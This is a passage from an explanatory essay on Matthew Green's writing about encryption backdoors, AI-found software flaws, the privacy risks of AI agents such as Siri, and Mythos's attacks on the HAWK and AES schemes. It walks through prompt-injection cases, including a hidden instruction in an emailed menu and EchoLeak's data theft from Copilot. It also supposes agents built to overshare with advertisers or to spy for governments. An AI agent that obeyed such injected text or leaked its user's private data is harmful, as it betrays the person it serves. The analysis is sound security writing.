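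In 2019 Judge Emmet Sullivan rejected the broad challenges but let the two men argue that the law was unconstitutional as applied to their own work. Green's part of that claim failed after the Library granted an exemption for his kind of research. In August 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the broad challenges. It held that the law regulates conduct, that its legitimate uses against piracy far outweigh any unconstitutional ones, and that the exemption process is not censorship. Officials still decide every three years what to exempt.

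### "Everything is about to 'go dark'"

According to MIT's handout, *Keys Under Doormats* influenced the Obama administration's decision not to pursue exceptional access. In August 2026, after a security conference in Baltimore, Green discussed the agencies' retreat in *Everything is about to "go dark"*, a post on his Cryptography Engineering blog. He gave the experts some credit, but he feared that American agencies had eased their demands for exceptional access mainly because they could buy another means of getting the data.

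The FBI called losing access to evidence "going dark." Apple began encrypting iPhone storage with a key derived from the passcode in 2010 and added end-to-end encrypted texts a year later. By 2016 nearly a billion people were using WhatsApp, which encrypted their messages and calls by default. That year the FBI went to court to make Apple help it open a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, and an outside company then offered to hack the phone. Green argues that agencies kept asking for backdoors over the next decade, but less urgently, because they could buy GrayKey, which unlocks phones in police custody, or Pegasus, which breaks into them remotely.

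All these tools depend on flaws that the manufacturer hasn't fixed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding such flaws, and models from OpenAI and Chinese developers soon showed that no single lab would control the ability. It sounds like good news for hackers. But a flaw that a company fixes is gone for everyone who installs the update, and companies are also starting to run AI checks on new code before a person sees it. Put crudely,

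flaws next month = flaws now + new flaws − flaws fixed

Green doesn't think anyone will find every bug, but he forecasts that by about August 2028 the most important programs will probably have no flaws left that an attacker can exploit remotely.

He is pleased about that as a security researcher, but he worries that agencies that can no longer hack phones will press companies to redesign their products for access. Some governments may hope to spy on foreigners this way, but he thinks AI would probably expose backdoors in exported software, and other countries might stop buying American products. The US would mostly weaken its own systems, just as it was learning to secure them. Green wrote that he had no idea what to do about it.

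I think the link between hacking and backdoors is weaker than Green suggests. Britain issued its order to Apple more than a year before Mythos, when police could still buy hacking tools. In Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech*, a contributor criticizes the "anti-security powers" in Bill C-22, a Canadian surveillance measure. Governments evidently don't wait for hacking to fail before they ask for backdoors. Green does say that the British debate had got worse, so his account best explains the lull in the United States.

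Others doubt that the agencies would lose so much access. A new law article, *Encryption and Globalization 15 Years Later*, distinguishes five ways that end-to-end encryption works in practice and finds that it blocks lawful access less completely than officials assume (abstract reprinted in Schneier, 2026, *Crypto-Gram*). The article urges "great skepticism" toward new demands for limits. This argues against granting backdoors, but it doesn't contradict Green, who predicts only that agencies will want them.

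A reader on Hacker News asked why AI would not find the new backdoors too. Others replied that the company would already know about them, and that an attacker could steal the credentials for using them. Green and his co-authors described much the same danger in 2015.

### Will defenders outpace attackers?

The weakest step in Green's argument is the claim that companies will fix flaws faster than new ones appear and attackers exploit them. Firefox is the best example on his side. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, noted that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in the browser and fixed them. Like Green, he expects software to become much more secure eventually, but he expects a deluge of attacks before then.

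Microsoft has had a harder time. ProPublica's reporters viewed a recording of a May 2026 meeting at which a manager described "a mad dash" to keep up with Mythos. Their story, which also ran on Techdirt's *vulnerabilities* page, said the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software, in April. A long list of known bugs is normal early in a cleanup, but attackers could exploit the bugs until Microsoft fixes them and its customers install the updates.

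New code may be the bigger problem. One programmer wrote on Hacker News that companies were using AI to add sloppy features, and guessed that they were creating insecure code faster than they were fixing the old code. Another commenter made the good counterpoint that police get into phones mainly through the underlying platform, which changes more slowly than apps and gets more fixes than new features. If that is right, iPhones could become very hard to hack while much of the internet remains insecure.

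Attackers have the same models. The Atlantic Council argues that AI can now help spyware companies at every stage, so firms with moderate resources can do work that once needed rare talent. Some vendors, such as the maker of Pegasus, reportedly kept several unknown flaws in reserve and moved to the next when a company patched one. According to testimony before the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Google discovered that a criminal group had also used AI to help find and exploit an unknown flaw, and worked with the software's maker to fix it before the group could use it on a mass scale.

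Stamos, Green's co-author in the Apple disputes, and two other security leaders gave a bleaker forecast in March. Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, reported that they thought AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. Both forecasts could come true if software improves after two bad years, but Green's forecast allows very little time before that improvement.

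So far the bad part is easier to see. Wright (2026) reported in *Governments of Canada and the U.K Become the Latest Targets* that Canada had detected several weeks of suspicious activity on government networks by attackers using AI tools, and might take some public services offline while it installed patches. However, government networks are a poor test of Green's claim about well-maintained products.

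In October 2026 Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, passed on a report that the company behind GrayKey had found a way around an iPhone defense that hampers police who have seized a phone. The defense restarts the phone into a more secure state after 72 hours without use. The new method shows that phone hacking still works, but GrayKey needs the phone in hand, and Green's forecast is about remote attacks. Even if he is right about those by August 2028, police may still be able to open many of the phones they seize, and they would then have less reason to demand a backdoor than he fears.

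## How did Green come to write about AI services, and what does he argue?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, a post from autumn 2026, Green says he tries hard not to work on AI except when he runs into it. He began writing about it in January 2025 with *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*. Phone makers were adding AI features to private conversations, such as Google's scam call detector and Apple Intelligence, while European politicians were debating laws that would have machines scan nearly every private message. Green expected the two developments to converge, because software that can understand your messages well enough to help you can also search them for the police.

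Green was responding to a paper on AI and end-to-end encryption by researchers at New York University and Cornell. He called it a good first stab at the subject, though he disagreed with some of its conclusions. He praised its overview of the law on consent, then told readers not to expect the law to protect them.

### Why the data leaves the phone

Messages and backups were fairly easy to encrypt end to end because a server can deliver or store them without reading them. But an AI model has to read a message to summarize it, and most phones lack the processing power, memory and battery to run a strong model. Green pointed out that even an expensive iPhone usually waits until it is charging at night to analyze photos, and that much of the world uses far cheaper phones. So the phone often has to send readable data to a more powerful computer.

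Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data, would avoid this in theory. Green thought it worked only for tiny models that a weak phone could run anyway, and he expected that to stay true for a long time.

Sending messages to an AI server doesn't break end-to-end encryption in the strict sense. Suppose a friend in your WhatsApp group turns on an assistant that uploads the group's messages. The messages reached your friend's phone securely, and encryption doesn't cover what a recipient does with them. But you may have understood the app's notice to mean that the company could never read them, and nobody asked you about the upload.

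Apple's answer, introduced in 2024, is Private Cloud Compute. It is a form of private inference, which means running an AI model on locked-down remote hardware so that its operator cannot see the user's data. The phone encrypts each request before sending it, but the server has to decrypt it to run the model, so Apple restricts what the server can do. The server loads only an approved operating system, which runs only approved software. It also reports a hash, a short fingerprint of that software, which must appear in a public log, so Apple can't secretly install a version that copies data. Requests go to randomly chosen servers, which keep nothing after they answer.

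Green called Apple's Private Cloud Compute "a vastly weaker guarantee than encryption". An attacker has to break the underlying mathematics to read an encrypted message, whereas Private Cloud Compute depends on Apple getting a lot of complicated hardware and software right. It also gathers valuable data in one place. He still rated it well above ordinary cloud processing at companies such as OpenAI, where he presumed that employees could log in to the servers.

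Green was already asking who else might give an AI assistant orders. The police could ask it whether its owner had cheated on his taxes, and they wouldn't have to read any of his messages. They could do this whether the model ran on the phone or in Apple's data center.

### A dinner for six

In May 2026 Green wrote about the encrypted reasoning that AI companies send to apps, and urged the companies to protect it better. Apple gave him a bigger subject on June 8, when it announced Siri AI. Apple (2026) said it could search a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions from the web and act across apps.

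The most demanding work, including tool use by AI agents, would run in Google's data centers. (An AI agent is a model that takes actions for a user, such as searching, sending messages or booking.) Apple promised in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* to keep control of the software there and to record every participating Google machine in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. Green found the details a bit vague when he wrote about the announcement the next day. He granted that the system was probably good enough to keep Google and Apple out of people's data, but he was still nervous.

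He asked readers to imagine an agent arranging a business dinner for six. The agent has to work out when everyone is free and in town, then choose a restaurant that suits the guests, one of whom is severely allergic to Szechuan peppercorn. It also has to find and book a table, mark the calendar and tell everyone.

The agent can do the first part in private. The dates and the allergy are in the user's texts, emails and notes, and Private Cloud Compute can process those without showing them to Apple. But the same messages may also reveal that Mike is having an affair. If the agent saves effort by reading messages as they arrive and keeping a "memory" of useful facts, it may already have recorded the affair.

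The privacy risk arises when the agent looks for a restaurant table, because it has to query a search engine or another company's AI model. A request for a table for six on Thursday, with no Szechuan food, reveals little. But the agent could also upload thirty facts about the guests for the more powerful outside model to sort through, which Green thought would be an efficient and fairly natural design. The company running that model would then have the facts, even though the private inference had worked perfectly. An agent with no outside contact would be safe, but Green compared it to an assistant locked in a windowless room without a phone.

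The first adversary Green considered was the company that designs the agent. Private conversations are extremely valuable for advertising, but people dislike the idea of companies scanning them. An agent has to work out what its user wants and turn that into searches. A company that runs the search engine and also writes the agent's instructions would profit if the agent revealed more than it needed to. Green had no evidence that any company had designed an agent this way, but he found it hard to believe that the chief executives of the big technology companies hadn't noticed the opportunity. He also credited Google with looking after people's searches well so far, with no leak like the AOL one that opens his thesis.

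Strangers are the second adversary, and the evidence for this threat is much better. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material an AI model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. Green borrowed the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can see private data, reads material from untrustworthy people and can send information out. An assistant that reads incoming email and sends invitations meets all three conditions. A stranger could email the host a menu containing a hidden instruction to copy recent messages into the invitation.

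Researchers have already shown that such attacks work on a commercial product. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes EchoLeak, a flaw that the company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. A single email contained instructions that Copilot carried out later, when the recipient asked it about something else. The stolen data was sent out through an image that loaded automatically, so the victim didn't have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before any known attack.

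NowSecure (2026), a company that tests mobile apps, reported that Apple called the problem an active research area and offered developers partial defenses, such as making users confirm risky actions. Confirmation would stop the invitation in the example above only if the host read it carefully before tapping "send". Green argued in the sandboxing post, which Willison (2026) quoted on October 1, that isolating agents is necessary but not enough, and that he worried most about obedient agents taking orders from the wrong people.

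Governments are the third adversary. An agent that can read everything and send messages can also detect crimes and report them. Green thought British rules already required more or less this of encrypted messaging services, and Britain was fighting Apple over its other encrypted services at the time. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but a company could have its agents look for crimes and report the serious ones to the police, much as Apple had planned to do with photos in 2021. Green gave no example of a government using an agent this way, but he warned that it would be easy, because the difference between a helpful agent, an advertising bot and a government spy is mainly how they are prompted.

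Green concluded that private inference probably protects people from the company running the hardware, but that this company is a very small part of the risk. Cryptographers have spent decades designing systems that prevent companies from looking at people's data, so that people don't have to trust a promise not to look. He thought that with agents, people would have to go back to relying on law, politics and corporate incentives.

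Green slightly overstated his case when he said that no cryptographic tool can stop an agent from oversharing with a search engine. Apple already uses private information retrieval, which is closely related to the oblivious transfer in Green's thesis, to hide what a phone is looking up from Apple's servers. But Apple's examples are narrow, such as finding a ready-made picture to match a phrase, and a restaurant can't take a booking without learning something about the party.

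### What Siri sends out

A reader commented that Green had misunderstood Siri. The reader said that the phone itself coordinates each request and calls on cloud models only when needed, that Siri gets its general knowledge from an index Apple builds from the web in advance, and that none of the models can reach the public internet. If that is right, no search company would learn about Mike's allergy. But the reader had not kept any sources and could only guess that Siri would book a table through apps on the phone.

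Apple's account mostly supports the first point. TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026), a report on an Apple briefing, describes a "system orchestrator" that builds the prompt and determines whether the phone or the cloud handles it.

The reader was only partly right about the web. Apple says in *Search & Privacy*, dated October 26, 2026, that when Siri needs the web, Apple may receive and store "your request or a subset of it". The request therefore goes to Apple's search service, so Green's picture of an agent handing thirty facts to an outside model doesn't match how Apple says Siri works by default. But the request still leaves Private Cloud Compute, where Apple promises to keep nothing, and Apple may use it to improve its search models. Users can also turn on extensions that pass requests to outside services.

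Apple says it doesn't link these searches to a user's account. This helps, but as in the AOL leak, the searches alone may identify a user. In June, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said of users' requests, "They’re never stored. They’re never accessible to anyone," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). That may be true of Private Cloud Compute, but given this policy, it is too broad for requests that need the web.

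Green's argument depends on what goes into that "subset", and Apple doesn't explain how Siri selects it. Siri might send only the cuisine and the date, or it might also include the reason for the dinner. Users can export a log of requests that went to Private Cloud Compute or to extensions, which researchers could use to start investigating.

Private data could still leak if Siri were cut off from the internet. Scientific American reported that in Apple's launch demonstration, Siri planned a party for a World Cup match. It took the schedule from the web, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages, and drafted an invitation to a group chat. This is similar to Green's dinner example. An invitation can carry private facts to the wrong people, and an incoming message can carry an injected instruction, even if Siri never opens a web page. Most of Green's argument therefore didn't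 depend on how Siri searches, the point on which the reader corrected him.

### HAWK and AES

On July 28, seven weeks after the Siri announcement, Anthropic published two advances in cryptanalysis, the part of Green's field that looks for weaknesses in encryption and signature schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos found both, at a cost of about $100,000 each. Green published his assessment the next day and thought one result mattered far more than the other.

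The important one was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had reached the third round of a US government competition for new standards, but nobody was using it yet. Its security depends on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that HAWK starts with a highly structured lattice and disguises it. An attacker has to recognize that the original and disguised lattices have the same shape.

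Mythos found a symmetry in the lattice that nobody had exploited. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, use it to turn the search for a secret key into a smaller problem, finding the shortest step between points in a lattice with about half as many dimensions:

n → n/2 + 1

The work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so halving the dimensions roughly halves the exponent. Anthropic estimated that finding a key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, would take 2^38 operations. The previous expectation was 2^64, about 67 million times as many. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

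HAWK's designers had proved that forging a signature would require solving the lattice puzzle. *Summary of the HAWK attack*, a Claude-written explainer on Green's blog, points out that their proof was correct, but they had overestimated how hard the puzzle was. Green noted that they could restore the lost security by doubling the key size. However, larger keys would eliminate HAWK's main attraction, its efficiency.

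The other result concerned AES, the cipher that protects data almost everywhere. The standard 128-bit version scrambles data in ten rounds, and Mythos attacked a weakened version with seven. Its attack improved on the best earlier one, from 2013, by a factor of 200 to 800. It still needs about 2^89 operations, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. Green thought the techniques were interesting but called the gain modest.

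He found it more worrying that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Mythos had applied known tools more thoroughly than people had. Léo Ducas, who co-designed HAWK, gave a similar account to Leiden University, saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later that week.

Green joked that Anthropic had told the model to get results and kept its nose to the grindstone until it did. The joke fits the AES work, where a researcher sent three substantive prompts over the three days that produced the main idea. It fits the HAWK work less well, because a researcher with a background in theoretical computer science helped manage that project for a week.

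Green also predicted that HAWK would very likely not become a standard. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's team confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme that same day, July 29. Ducas said that HAWK could still be made secure but would then be too inefficient to compete.

### Checking the results

Green's main concern for researchers was how to check what the models produce. He had been testing ideas on an unreleased model and had received some surprising answers to questions that had interested him for years. But he wrote that models are much better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code to see whether it finds the key, but nobody can run the AES attack, so experts have to study the argument for it. Mythos took a week to find that attack, and two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer,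 took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right.

Proof-checking software can help, but a person still has to make sure it checks the theorem that matters. One commenter, an applied cryptographer, feared that conferences would be overwhelmed by competent papers that combine existing protocols, because a model can now write one in hours.

Green warned his readers against dismissing the models as "glorified autocomplete", because he had seen measurable progress in only five months. He also warned them against believing that "AGI is already here", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at almost any mental task. He compared working with the models to wading in a pond whose floor suddenly drops away. In July 2026 a researcher could still find the drop easily, but Green could feel it moving outward.

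He expected ciphers like AES to hold up fairly well because their designers make them messy on purpose. Public-key encryption worried him more because it needs a mathematical problem that is easy to set but hard to solve without a secret, and people have found only a handful. Green doubted that enough people had studied even the old ones, such as RSA, to rule out better attacks. The timing was good, though, because the world was already moving to new schemes that resist quantum computers, and AI could test them before everyone depended on them.

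That autumn, in a short blog post titled *New website*, he introduced bitsofwork.org, a survey that estimates how many hours people have spent trying to break the problems behind public-key encryption. He is compiling it with Claude and GPT-6 Astra, calls it a work in progress, and expects people to argue with his methods. The survey would presumably miss the hours that intelligence agencies have spent in secret. Even an accurate count would be only a rough guide to safety, since HAWK had survived two years of expert review before a model halved its strength in 60 hours.
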